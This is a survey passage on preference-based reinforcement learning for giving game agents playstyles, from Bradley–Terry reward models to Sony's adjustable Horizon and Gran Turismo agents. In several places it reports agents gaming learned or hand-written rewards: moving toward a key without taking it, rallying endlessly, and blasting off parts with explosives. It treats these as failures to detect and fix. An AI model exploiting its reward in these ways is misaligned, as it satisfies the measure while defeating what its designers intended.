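The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that all judges share one scale. A studio might ask players which agent they would like as a partner on the ice. Half prefer a careful agent and half prefer a fast one. A third agent is a bit too slow for the players who want speed and a bit too reckless for those who want care. Players in each camp prefer their own favourite to this middle agent in 80% of comparisons, and prefer the middle agent to the other camp's favourite in 95%.

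If the studio pools the answers from both camps, the middling agent beats the careful one in (20% + 95%)/2 = 57.5% of comparisons, and beats the fast one equally often. The careful and fast agents each win half of their comparisons with each other. The middling agent therefore gets the highest score, 0.30 above the others, and an agent trained on this reward will learn to play like it, even though players in each camp prefer their favourite to the middling agent 80% of the time.

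The scores fit the pooled percentages exactly, so the team can't detect the two camps from the fit and has to look at the answers judge by judge. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting one model to people with hidden differences ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how well it does on average against all the others. Borda count tends to favour options that few people strongly dislike. That may be a reasonable compromise if the studio can ship only one partner, but if it can ship two, one for each camp would be better, and the pooled scores don't show this.

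Some judges share the same idea of the style but are less reliable, and in that case it makes sense to give them less weight. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a version of the model with a coefficient $\beta_j$ for each judge:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j (R_A - R_B)}}$$

As with the simulated judges of Lee and colleagues, a higher $\beta_j$ means more reliable choices. Estimating the coefficient requires some pairs whose scores are known, such as the known-answer pairs in each judging session. If one judge gets 95% of them right and another 75%, the first judge's coefficient should be about 2.7 times as large (ln 19 divided by ln 3). But the coefficient only accounts for differences in reliability. If a judge like Ben consistently uses another definition of "careful", the program will treat his view as noise.

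*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) also fits a single reward to many unreliable judges, but it weights the reward models instead of the people. Each model compresses a moment of play into a probability distribution, which training pushes strongly toward a fixed reference. The method treats a model's remaining departure from the reference as a sign of confidence and gives that model's prediction more weight. The push toward the reference also keeps predicted rewards within a narrow range, so contradictory answers shift them less.

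The researchers report consistent improvements on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. The 100 judges for each task were programs that all worked from the same true reward but had randomly assigned faults, such as short-sightedness or an error rate of up to 20%. The method can therefore help with careless judges, but the experiments don't show how it would handle two groups of judges who want different things.

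*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) compared separate models with a combined one, using data from an earlier study. In that study, 50 people watched agents learn three games (bowling, finding treasure and hide-and-seek) and rated them continuously from −1 to 1. The same person gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times, so Ji and Chen turned the ratings into comparisons in two ways.

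The individual version compares only moments that are close together in time. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. The moment with the higher rating is preferred, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, which counts as a tie. Each person's pairs then train a separate reward model.

The voting version starts with these 50 models. Each one scores the pairs from other people, and the program averages their votes into a label between 0 and 1. If the models split evenly on a pair, its label is near ½. These labels train the final reward model, which takes over when the person stops giving feedback.

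The original study had also given participants cognitive tests. With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest, the individual version did better in all three games than the earlier method, which predicted the ratings directly. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the earlier method in the treasure game. The voting version did best with both groups. In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, it also beat a reward that experts had written by hand.

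Ji and Chen also tried two simpler ways of combining people's judgments. Keeping only the majority's choice did worse than keeping the share of votes, presumably because it treats a 26–24 split like a unanimous decision. Training one model on everybody's comparisons worked well in bowling but fell behind in the two harder games. So a team with several judges may get better results by fitting a model to each judge and then combining the models, even if it wants a single agent.

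This carries over to playstyle only in part. Participants in the study gave ratings and did not compare clips, so the 45 pairs produced from ten ratings still reflect only ten judgements. More importantly, they were all rating progress at a game with a clear goal, where it is reasonable to treat disagreement as noise. Voting on the icy grid would still favour the middling partner, whose average share of votes against the careful and fast agents is 57.5%, the same as in the pooled data.

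If judges differ in taste, the team should fit a separate reward model to each judge's answers. That leaves little data for each model, since 300 answers from ten judges is only 30 each. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a compromise in which the program learns a few rewards and treats the answers as a mixture of them. With two camps of equal size, it could fit each reward to about 150 answers. The designer can then train an agent for each camp, or decide that only one camp's taste suits the game.

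### Asking for reasons

A comparison doesn't show why the judge chose one clip over the other. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to ask judges for their reasons. The agent was a simulated off-road robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For each of 350 pairs of routes, a person chose the better one and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

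The reward model outputs the usual reward for each step and a prediction of which reasons the person ticked for the preferred route. Both outputs depend on the same inner layer of the network, so learning to predict the reasons should push that layer to represent what people care about. The researchers also tried regularisation, a remedy that needs no extra answers. It penalises rewards that are very large or that jump from one step to the next.

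They then trained robots on the task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators compared the resulting routes without knowing which robot had produced each one.

| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal (weight 0.1) | Annotators' preference (weight 0.1) | Reached the goal (weight 0.2) | Annotators' preference (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
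| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons clearly improved on comparisons alone. But the annotators liked the results of regularisation at least as much, and adding reasons to it didn't raise their preference further. Using all three produced the widest clearance around obstacles at both weights, which fits the reason "safe clearance", although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Three annotators and four test scenes are too few to settle which combination is best. Regularisation is a sensible first choice because it takes no human time.

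Asking judges for reasons may be more useful for finding out what they mean. On the icy grid, the question sheet could follow each choice with a short list of reasons to tick: "keeps further from the pits", "stops before moving", "moves more slowly", "other". If Ana keeps ticking the first reason and Ben the second, the team can see that they define "careful" differently before it fits a reward model to either definition. If most judges tick "moves more slowly", the designer can see early that the agent is likely to learn to dawdle.

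## Training the agent without losing its skill

Once the team has a reward model for careful play, the ice agent has two rewards to learn from: the task reward for crossing and the learned style reward. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} + w \, R_{\text{style}}$$

The agent plays as before if the weight $w$ is too low, and may stop trying to reach the line if $w$ is too high. The team also has to decide whether to train a new network, an agent that imitates people, or an agent that already wins.

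### How much weight the style needs

On the icy grid, the fast policy has an average task return of 0.85 and the careful policy 0.70. The judges' choices gave them style scores of 0 and 1.10, which we can treat here as totals for a whole run. Careful play becomes the better policy when

$$0.70 + 1.10w > 0.85 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \frac{0.15}{1.10} \approx 0.14$$

Below that weight, training favours the fast policy, no matter how well the reward model predicts judges' choices. The star-collecting policy has a lower task return and a lower style score (0.41) than the careful one, so no positive weight makes it the best of the three.

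The weight also has an upper limit, because a reward model can be wrong about play that was rare in its training data. Suppose it gives a style score of 2.0 to an agent that stays on safe ice and never heads for the line. That agent's task return is 0, but it scores higher overall than the careful agent when $2.0w$ exceeds $0.70 + 1.10w$, which means a weight above about 0.78. The team therefore needs a weight between 0.14 and 0.78, and it doesn't know either limit in advance.

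The limits also depend on how often the judges prefer one style to the other. If they had picked careful over fast in 90% of comparisons instead of 75%, the gap in style scores would be ln 9 (2.20), and a weight of 0.07 would be enough. A weight that suits one reward model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if both describe the same style. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) rescaled their learned reward to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores among the training runs, a detail they call crucial but often overlooked. Rescaling makes weights easier to compare, but the team still has to find a good one, and each attempt means training the agent again.

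### Three proposals for balancing the rewards

*Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021), from the team that built the Microsoft Research prototype, aims to spare designers this trial and error. It proposes adding a style to an agent that can already do the task, by comparing clips as in the prototype. The designer can then try several styles without repeating the most compute-intensive part of the training. The paper's other two proposals concern how to add the learned style reward to the task reward.

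One of these is potential-based reward shaping. At each step, the agent receives the current style reward minus the style reward from the step before. Over a run of $T$ steps, these differences add up to

$$(s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + \dots + (s_T - s_{T-1}) = s_T - s_0$$

where $s_t$ is the style reward at step $t$. Everything in the middle cancels, so an agent can't collect more by loitering on safe ice. Microsoft Research gives the example of an agent that earns points for crossing a finish line and learns to step back and cross it again. With shaping, it loses the points each time it steps back.

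But the reward for a careful route also cancels. If the fast and careful agents start and finish on the same squares, shaping gives them the same total, and the fast agent is still 0.15 ahead. By design, shaping guarantees that the best policy for the original task stays the best. It can make a good policy easier to learn, but it can't make the agent give up task reward for a style.

That makes the wall experiment hard to interpret. Microsoft Research reports that shaping kept the task reward high and produced the desired style. Aytemiz and colleagues write that shaping doesn't change the resulting behaviour but makes it much easier to reach. If keeping away from the walls takes extra time, an exact version of the technique should eventually lead the agent back to the shortest path. Perhaps training stopped before that happened, or the implementation departed from the theory. If the desired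 style lowers the task reward, a team should use an ordinary style reward and control its weight.

The third proposal is a program that controls the weight. The designer sets the lowest acceptable task return, $G_{\min}$, and the program adjusts the weight during training:

$$w = w_{\max} \, \frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_0 - G_{\min}}$$

Here $G_0$ is the agent's task return before style training and $G$ is its current return. The weight starts at its maximum and falls to zero as the agent approaches the limit. The designer can choose a limit with a concrete meaning in the game. For example, if the agent loses a point per second, a limit of −15 requires it to arrive within 15 seconds.

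On the ice, $G_0$ is 0.85. With a limit of 0.65 and a maximum weight of 1, an agent that has learned to play carefully has a return of 0.70 and a weight of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which is enough to keep it careful. With a limit of 0.75, careful play always falls below the limit, and the program would keep pushing the agent back and forth between the two styles. The designer therefore has to set the limit low enough to allow for the return lost by playing in the preferred style.

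Microsoft Research tested five minimums for the task reward, from 150 (the agent's starting reward) down to 110. The program kept the reward above the minimum each time, and the agent stayed further from the walls as the minimum dropped. At 150, the agent could not give up any reward and failed to move away from the walls. This is good evidence that the method works when the team can measure the style and the task reward reliably, but it comes from one simple navigation task.

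### Starting with an untrained agent

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips starting from a random network, so prior training isn't always necessary, but a large game is hard to learn without it. On the *Bleeding Edge* map that Jelley and colleagues used, an agent acting at random never reached any of the three places where players leave the starting area, so judges comparing its clips would have no basis for preferring one over another.

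Liu and colleagues tested how much it helps to teach a style to an agent that already knows the task. They used three simulated bodies, including the HalfCheetah runner, with four styles for each. Some agents spent five million steps learning the normal task and then one million learning a style. Others learned the style from scratch, with half of each training batch taken from recordings of it. After one million steps, the agents trained from scratch had task returns further from those in the recordings than the pretrained agents did in all 12 tests. After six million steps, this was still true in 10 of the 12.

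One trained agent can be the starting point for every style, so this approach saves more training as the number of styles grows. Training four styles this way takes nine million steps, compared with 24 million if each agent trains from scratch for six million.

### Starting from human play

*Bleeding Edge* is a team combat game released for the Xbox One in 2020. On the study's map, each team begins on a small island with three jump pads that launch players onto different parts of the main island. A good player reaches a pad in about ten seconds. Human players use all three pads, but Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always used the pad the researchers chose. The agent's only input was the screen image, ten times a second, and it controlled the game through the same buttons and joysticks as a human player.

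They followed the stages by which companies train chatbots:

1. A network with 103 million parameters learned to predict players' next actions from 9,875 hours of recorded play. In 1,000 test runs it reached a jump pad 56% of the time, and it favoured the middle one, as people do.
2. The network then imitated 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad. It now reached a pad in 89% of runs and used the three more evenly.
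3. This agent played another 2,400 runs, of which 1,000 were for training a reward model and 1,400 for testing it. A program ranked the runs. Reaching the chosen pad beat reaching another pad, which beat reaching none, and a shorter run beat a longer one with the same outcome.
4. A reward model learned from these rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. It took its inputs from the agent's own network instead of learning to interpret the screen from scratch.
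5. The agent played 9,600 online episodes, about a day of real-time play. The reward model gave each finished run a single score, and a simple learning algorithm called REINFORCE reinforced the actions in high-scoring runs.

The thousands of hours of ordinary play in the first stage helped the agent reach the pads. It failed about 10% of the time, compared with about 20% for a network trained only on the 300 successful runs. The researchers also noticed that when the network trained only on those runs missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it kept running into the wall. The agent that had also learned from ordinary play could turn round and try again, although no player did this in the 300 runs.

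The reward model reached over 90% preference accuracy with only about 100 comparisons. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many in less than an hour. But the program compared every run in a set with every other, so 15 runs would give 105 pairs. The result doesn't show that 100 comparisons of unrelated clips would work as well, especially if the judge makes mistakes.

Even the reward model trained on 100 comparisons got the agent to go consistently to the left-hand pad when that was the target. When the target was the right-hand pad, the same procedure stalled at a success rate of around 40%.

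The reason was that the agent had rarely succeeded from the right-hand starting points. Players start at one of four points, two of them on the right, and of the runs that reached the right-hand pad before online training, only 1% had started from those two. REINFORCE can only strengthen behaviour that the agent already shows occasionally. If the agent reached this pad in about 30% of all runs, only about 3 in every 1,000 runs would be successes from the right-hand points. That would give about 29 such successes in the 9,600 online episodes, or one for every 20 or so updates to the network. An agent that learned to go right only from the other two points could succeed in at most half of its runs, so a plateau near 40% is about what one would expect.

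Imitating the 300 runs made the agent more reliable but less varied. When the researchers skipped that stage, the agent learned the two targets more evenly, but more slowly and with a lower final success rate.

A better remedy was to add a stage before online training, in which the agent imitated the 20% of the 1,000 training runs that the reward model scored highest. Jelley and colleagues call this preference fine-tuning. With it, the agent learned to reach the right-hand pad almost every time within the same 9,600 episodes, and learned to reach the left-hand target faster. Hardly any of the imitated runs can have begun on the right, so the agent presumably learned to head for the pad wherever it started.

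A program generated all the preferences in this experiment and made no mistakes. Reaching a particular pad is also easier to define than looking careful. The experiment therefore shows that the training stages work together in a modern console game with pixels as input, but not that people can teach a subtle style this way. The method also needs a large archive of human play, which a studio won't have for a game it hasn't released.

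These figures come from the first version of the paper, dated June 2024. In a December 2025 revision, Jelley and colleagues present the work as a position paper. They argue that agents should be trained like large language models and offer the game experiment as a proof of concept.

### Starting from an agent that wins

A studio may already have an agent that plays well but in the wrong style. Liu and colleagues designed ALIGN-GAP (Alignment of Game AI to Preferences) for this situation. It works as follows:

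1. An agent trains on the task reward until it plays well.
2. The team collects ten recorded episodes in the desired style. The program pairs pieces of them with pieces of the agent's own play, each 64 steps long, and labels the recorded piece as the better one every time. A reward model learns from these pairs.
3. The program calibrates the reward. It scores a piece of the agent's new play, then replaces the actions with those that the original agent would have taken in the same situations, and scores it again. The agent's style reward is the difference between the two scores.
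4. Training gradually replaces the task reward with the calibrated style reward:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{calibrated}}$$

The share $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over a million steps.

On open ice, the original agent and the careful one both walk straight ahead, so the calibrated reward is zero. Next to a pit, the original agent walks on while the careful one turns away, so the new agent is rewarded for turning away. The baseline is always the original agent, before any style training, so the reward remains after the new agent learns to turn.

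Calibration also keeps the agent from gaining reward by making the game last longer when the reward model scores every step a little too high. Both versions of the play have the same number of steps, so the error cancels out.

Liu and colleagues report that ALIGN-GAP did better than the fine-tuning methods they compared it with on 17 of 21 tasks (12 with simulated bodies and 9 in Atari games). They judged each method by how close its agent's task return came to the recorded player's. As they acknowledge, agents with similar returns can have different styles. On the ice, the careful agent and a fast agent that falls in 22% of its runs both have a return of 0.70.

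The simulated bodies allow a better test of style because the researchers knew the reward that defined each style. Measured by that reward, ALIGN-GAP came closer to the recorded runner than every competing method in 11 of 12 tests. These rankings correlated at 0.87 with human evaluations of the agents. For Atari, the evidence of style is mostly a few pictures. In *Space Invaders*, one player attacked mainly the second and fourth columns, and the agent meant to copy that player left a similar pattern of surviving invaders.

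### Whether people prefer what they do

Labelling recorded play as better takes little effort, since nobody has to judge the clips. But people don't always play the way they would like to, or the way they would like an agent to play. A beginner on the ice may try to avoid a pit and slide into it anyway, and ALIGN-GAP would label that clip as better than the agent's clean crossing. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes the recordings from the agent's play, which can include mistakes, slow reactions and quirks of the controller. A careful player may also want a bold partner.

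The assumption is more reasonable if the designer chose the recordings as good examples of the style. The label then reflects the designer's judgement, although every moment of a recording still counts as equally good. A team can check the labels by showing judges 100 of the automatically labelled pairs, without saying which clip is the recording, and asking which clip is more careful. If the judges pick the recording in 95 pairs, the automatic labels are probably good enough. If they pick it in only 60, they disagree with 40% of the labels, far more than the 10% error rate that often spoiled training in Lee and colleagues' simulations.

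The experiments on ALIGN-GAP show that an agent can pick up a style from ten recordings, but not what happens when the recordings contain the habits and mistakes of real players, because none of the recordings were of people playing. Although the paper calls them human data, the recordings of simulated bodies came from other trained agents, and the Atari recordings came from a Google archive of play by DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, while it was learning.

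### Learning styles directly from play traces

A team with many recordings of play can train agents without a reward model. Ingram, van Alten and colleagues sort the recordings into styles and then train an agent to imitate each style (*Creating Diverse Play-Style-Centric Agents through Behavioural Cloning*). A neural network compresses each recording, including the order of events, into a short list of numbers, and a clustering program groups recordings with similar lists. The researchers then rank the recordings in each group by skill, keep the best, and train a separate agent to predict the actions in each group's selection.

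They tested this on a grid game with four known styles, on simulated players in *MiniDungeons*, and on recordings of people playing *Super Mario Bros.* They report that the agents imitated the recorded play accurately and had distinct, recognisable styles.

This approach doesn't show what people prefer, but the designer can watch a few recordings from each group and choose the group that fits the game. However, the groups reflect the largest differences in the data, which may be in skill or in the level played. The method also can't produce a style that hardly anyone plays, such as the pure Monster Killer in *MiniDungeons 2*.

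Keeping the most skilful recordings helps preserve skill, but the team has to choose a suitable measure of skill. If the team ranks careful players on the ice by how quickly they finish, it will tend to keep the least careful ones.

Imitation also needs far more data than ALIGN-GAP does. When Liu and colleagues trained new HalfCheetah runners purely to imitate ten recorded episodes, the runners' returns were around zero for the three styles in which the recorded runner scored more than 100. Ingram and colleagues add that an imitator is unlikely to recover from a situation that its recordings don't cover. This happened to the agent that kept running into the wall in *Bleeding Edge*.

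A team can also combine the two approaches. Liu and colleagues used clustering to find three styles per game in their Atari tests, then gave ALIGN-GAP ten episodes of each style. On the ice, the team could use clustering to find recordings of play that looks careful, then ask judges whether it is.

### When the predicted reward rises but play gets worse

A reward model is reliable only for play similar to what judges have seen. Training pushes the agent toward whatever scores highest, which may be play that no judge has seen or would like. The predicted style reward then rises while judges increasingly prefer clips from earlier in training.

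In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested their method on nine Atari games, and it did better than imitation alone in seven. They also took reward models from finished training runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the predicted reward went up while the real score stayed low. One agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* kept moving towards a key without picking it up.

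Preference accuracy on old clips won't reveal this problem, because they don't show the agent's new trick. The team needs to keep showing judges new clips alongside clips from an earlier stage of training. If the reward model scores the new clips 1.4 points higher, judges should choose them in about 80% of pairs. If judges choose the new clips in only 45 of 100 pairs, the team should pause training until it has added these judgments to the data and refit the reward model.

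Jelley and colleagues recommend the same cycle, and note that Meta went through five versions of the reward model for its language model Llama 2. In games, the main evidence for continuing to collect comparisons comes from Christiano and colleagues, whose *Pong* agent rallied endlessly when trained only on early answers. An alternative is to penalise the agent for moving too far from its original policy. Jelley and colleagues tried this and found it unnecessary, probably because they trained only the last layers of the network.

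A test on unseen comparisons does help when the reward model is wrong from the start. Jelley and colleagues also trained reward models that used a random compression of the screen instead of the agent's own network. For the right-hand pad, adding more comparisons lowered these models' preference accuracy to about 20%, much worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to give higher rewards to short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad began. More comparisons of similar runs only reinforced the mistake. The models built on the agent's network avoided this problem and reached about 100% accuracy with the most data.

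### When the agent forgets how to play

An agent can also lose its skill when its reward changes suddenly. When this happens, task return drops sharply soon after style training begins, often without any gain in style. Liu and colleagues saw this when they switched a trained agent directly to the learned reward. The table gives the final task returns for HalfCheetah, calculated from the differences they report.

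| Style of the recorded runner | Recorded runner | Agent switched directly to the learned reward | ALIGN-GAP agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for moving forward | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No penalty for effort | 125 | 111 | 125 |
| Tenfold credit for moving forward | 105 | 0 | 104 |
| Tenfold penalty for effort | 115 | −1 | 107 |

In the last two rows, the agent that switched directly lost almost all its return, although the runner it was meant to copy was good at the task. ALIGN-GAP avoided this, and the gradual change of reward seems to be the main reason. When Liu and colleagues ranked nine agents by how well they matched each style, the full method had an average rank of 1.3 over the 12 tests. Without calibration its average was 2.9, and without the gradual change it was 5.4.

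The exact schedule seems to matter less. A schedule that completes half the change in the first 14% of training gave similar results on HalfCheetah. The researchers also prove that, with a steady change, the reward's average distance from the task reward is at most two thirds of the final style reward's distance from it. Distance here measures how differently two rewards rank behaviour. The gradual change therefore makes the transition easier for the agent but leaves the final reward unchanged.

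By the end of ALIGN-GAP's training, the task reward has no weight. That is fine if the recordings show skilful play and the reward model has captured the skill. Otherwise the designer should stop earlier. If we ignore calibration, the careful policy on the ice becomes the best one when $\alpha$ passes 0.12, and the agent that never heads for the line becomes the best at 0.44. A schedule that runs to 1 would therefore end with an agent that doesn't finish. The designer could combine the gradual change with a minimum task return, like the one Aytemiz and colleagues propose, and stop raising $\alpha$ when the agent's return falls to that minimum, though nobody appears to have tested that combination.

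### When the style is too rare to learn

Training can't reinforce a style that the agent almost never plays, as the example of the right-hand jump pad showed. When this happens, the style reward barely changes during training, but averaging it over all starting points can hide the problem.

Before online training, the team should count how often the agent already plays in the desired style from each starting square. For example, the ice agent might cross carefully in one out of three runs from the left side but only one out of 200 from the right. With 16 runs per update, half from each side, careful play from the right would appear about once every 25 updates. The team could then have the agent imitate its highest-scoring runs first, which worked in *Bleeding Edge*. If even those include no careful runs from the right, a person can record a few.

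## Letting a designer or player set the style after training

An agent trained with a fixed style reward has only one style, which may not suit everyone. On the ice, half of the players wanted a careful partner and half wanted a fast one. The best style can also change during a game, as when a racing driver saves the tyres for ten laps and then attacks. If the designer finds the finished agent slightly too timid, the team has to retrain it with a different style weight.

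The alternative is a style-conditioned policy, a network that receives one or more numbers describing the requested style along with its observation of the game. These numbers vary between training games, and the reward varies with them. In the ice example, the input could be the style weight $w$, and the network would learn to play fast when the weight is 0 and carefully when it is 0.3. After training, a designer or player changes the style by changing the number.

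### How Sony trained adjustable agents

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, describe agents of this kind that Sony built for the action game *Horizon Forbidden West*, the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* and a simulated walking humanoid. The main form of the reward is

$$r(s, a; \theta) = r_{\text{task}}(s, a) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i \, r_{\text{style},i}(s, a)$$

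where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $\theta_i$ is the weight on style $i$. A positive weight encourages the style, a negative one discourages it, and zero expresses no preference. The task reward stays the same throughout.

In *Horizon*, Aloy fights machines that resemble animals. The agent controls her with PlayStation controller inputs five times a second, using data from the game engine instead of pixels. It has 18 style weights: one for melee (close combat with a spear), one for traps, six for particular weapons, seven for elemental effects such as fire and frost, and three for removing particular types of machine part. Setting every weight to zero gives a default style, which relies mostly on an explosive weapon called the Skykiller. Giving that weapon a negative weight produces a "No Skykiller" style. These two bring the total to 20 styles.

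Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each fight, the program draws a set of weights and keeps them until the fight ends. In 87% of fights, it picks one style at random, draws that style's weight from its allowed range and sets the others to zero. In 10% it draws all 18 weights independently, and in 3% it sets them all to zero.
2. The agent fights one of 19 types of machine in one of three locations, and the program stores what happens.
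3. When the agent learns from a stored step, the program also draws four new sets of weights and calculates what reward the step would have earned under each. The agent therefore learns from five versions of every step.

This relabelling is possible because the weights affect only the reward. A spear thrust does the same damage whatever style the agent was trying to follow, so a fight in the melee style also contains information about how to use traps and how not to use them. The learning algorithm has to learn from actions that the policy would not choose under the new weights, so algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own play can't reuse experience this way.

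Capobianco and colleagues tested these choices against two of the toughest machines. Without relabelling, the win rate and style adherence fell sharply. Drawing all the weights independently in every fight also did much worse, because many of the styles conflict. More surprisingly, training each style only at the exact weight used in the test did much worse than training it on a range of weights.

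### Adherence and what it costs

The team trained five agents from different random starting points and tested each in 20 styles against 19 machines in three locations, with ten fights per combination, or 57,000 in total. They set the requested style to about 95% of its maximum weight. Adherence, scored from 0 to 1, is the share of damage that came from the requested weapon or effect for most styles. For the part-removal styles, it is the share of the relevant parts that the agent removed.

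| Requested style | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | – | 1.00 |
| Skykiller | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Fire | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.96 |

The agent follows most style requests well, but a few only partly. To test whether learning 20 styles at once was the problem, the team trained a specialist agent for each of five styles. The melee specialist was slightly better than the adjustable agent on both measures. The shock specialist raised the style score to 0.56 but won only 71% of its fights. The canister specialist did worse on both measures. One adjustable agent therefore lost little compared with separate agents, and the low scores are probably because these styles are hard to carry out.

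The agent can also change style in the middle of a fight, although it never did so in training. When the team requested a different weapon mid-fight, the agent selected it after an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds, and still won nearly all its fights. These figures cover only the six weapon styles, where a change is easy to detect. A switch from bold to careful play might take longer to notice.

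When the team raised the melee weight across its range, the style score rose and the win rate fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.4. That is much lower than the average of 0.83 in the table, which comes from a weight close to the maximum. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the team may have used tougher opponents when varying the weight. The win rate did depend on the opponent. Across all 20 styles, the agent won all 1,140 of its fights against the Lancehorn, but fewer than 60% against the Slaughterspine.

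In *Gran Turismo*, settings for saving fuel and tyres let the agent drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop. Maximum saving added 2 to 3 seconds to each lap. In an invented example, tyres normally last 10 laps, the race has 12, and a stop takes 25 seconds. Maximum saving would add about 30 seconds, more than the stop. But the tyres only need to last 20% longer, and a milder setting might achieve that while adding less than 25 seconds. The best setting depends on the race, so it helps to be able to choose it at the time.

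Another *Gran Turismo* control sets how aggressively the agent drives. It consists of two distances, one ahead or behind (up to 2 metres) and one to the side (up to 1 metre), and the agent loses reward whenever it comes closer than that to another car. With a smaller side distance, the agent won more races but had more collisions.

Engineers wrote all of these style rewards by hand. The reported results measure how well the agent performs and follows a requested style, such as fighting with a spear, but not players' opinions, including whether they would enjoy fighting beside it.

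### Removing parts with explosives

The part-removal styles show how an agent can satisfy a hand-written reward without playing as the designer intended. The machines in *Horizon* carry weapons, shields and canisters that a player can target and remove. The agent earned the reward whether it detached a part or destroyed it, so it learned to fire the Skykiller's explosives, which often removed several parts at once. Capobianco and colleagues call this strategy crude, even though the agent removed more than twice as many parts as in other styles. A designer who wanted precise shooting would have to reward only detached parts, or have judges watch the fights.

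The part-removal reward was also very large. According to the paper's reward tables, the agent can earn up to 1,500 points for removing one part, while dying loses it 500. The weakest machine, the Burrower, has 95 health, and removing all of that health earns 2.85 points from the task reward. The agent ran out of time in 57 of its 1,140 fights against Burrowers. The researchers attribute this to the agent chasing the machine in search of the perfect shot.

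Even a style that scores well may look different after retraining. For the elemental styles, the agent earns most of its reward for damage done while the enemy is burning or frozen, for example, regardless of the weapon used. The five trained agents ended up using different combinations of weapons. If a designer likes how one version plays with fire, the team should save that version, because retraining with the same reward may not reproduce it.

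### Setting a weight or a target

Before Sony's work, *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022) introduced CARI, a game agent that takes reward weights as input so that a single training process covers a continuum of playstyles. Capobianco and colleagues note that this work used a small, turn-based game.

A weight tells the agent how much a quality is worth, not how much of it to show. Suppose the ice agent can keep up to three squares away from the pits, and each square costs it 0.05 of task return. If the style reward pays 0.04 per square, the best distance is zero. If it pays 0.06, the best distance is three. No weight reliably produces two squares, so a slider for the weight would work like a switch. (If each extra square cost more than the last, some weights would produce the distances in between.)

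The alternative is to ask for an amount. *UBCL*, which stands for Uniform Behavior Conditioned Learning, does this in a two-a-side game where players collect coins and diamonds and attack opponents. Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, describe each player with six numbers between 0 and 1: the shares of the score that come from coins, diamonds and kills, the total score, the share of the map visited and the average distance from the teammate. The agent receives its current numbers and a target, and earns a reward for getting closer:

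$$r_t = \lambda \, \frac{\lVert b_{t-1} - b^* \rVert - \lVert b_t - b^* \rVert}{\lVert b^* \rVert}$$

Here $b_t$ is the agent's behaviour so far, $b^*$ is the target and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The double bars mean distance. Apart from discounting, the steps in between cancel out, as they do in potential-based shaping, but here that does no harm because the final numbers summarise the whole game. If the behaviour starts at zero, the total is

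$$\lambda \left(1 - \frac{\lVert b_T - b^* \rVert}{\lVert b^* \rVert}\right)$$

so an agent that matches the target exactly earns $\lambda$.

There is no separate reward for winning. An agent with a low target for its total score would deliberately play worse than it could. This could be useful for creating an easy opponent, but it is a mistake if the designer only wanted a different style.

Cilan and Özgövde also trained a version of CARI in their game. It mostly produced extreme behaviour, while *UBCL* also covered the middle of the range. *UBCL* was most accurate on the measures based on score. Its agent tended to move more than requested, and it was worst at keeping the requested distance from its teammate, which had its own targets. Some requests are also impossible, since the players on a map can't all collect most of its coins.

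Targets can come from records of real players. *Automated Play-Testing through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont et al., 2022) follows CARI with CARMI, an agent that takes relative measures of behaviour as input. CARMI needs only summary data from a small amount of human play, and the researchers report that it can reproduce players' styles on levels it wasn't trained on. *UBCL* needs no human data in training and can take a person's six numbers as its target, for example to stand in for a player who has lost their connection. But two players with the same six numbers may play very differently, and Cilan and Özgövde leave a study with people to future work.

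### Hand-written or learned style rewards

Writing style rewards by hand makes the most sense when the game already counts what the designer cares about, such as spear damage or tyre wear. The team needs no judges, and an engineer can read the formula when something goes wrong. *Stack more levels* (2026) takes this approach in a *Mario*-style game. Its agents all earn a reward for each new segment of the level they reach, and bonuses encourage some to fight enemies or collect coins. A third style, the runner, needs no bonus for speed, because detours earn it nothing. Each style has its own agent, though, so a player can't move gradually from one to another.

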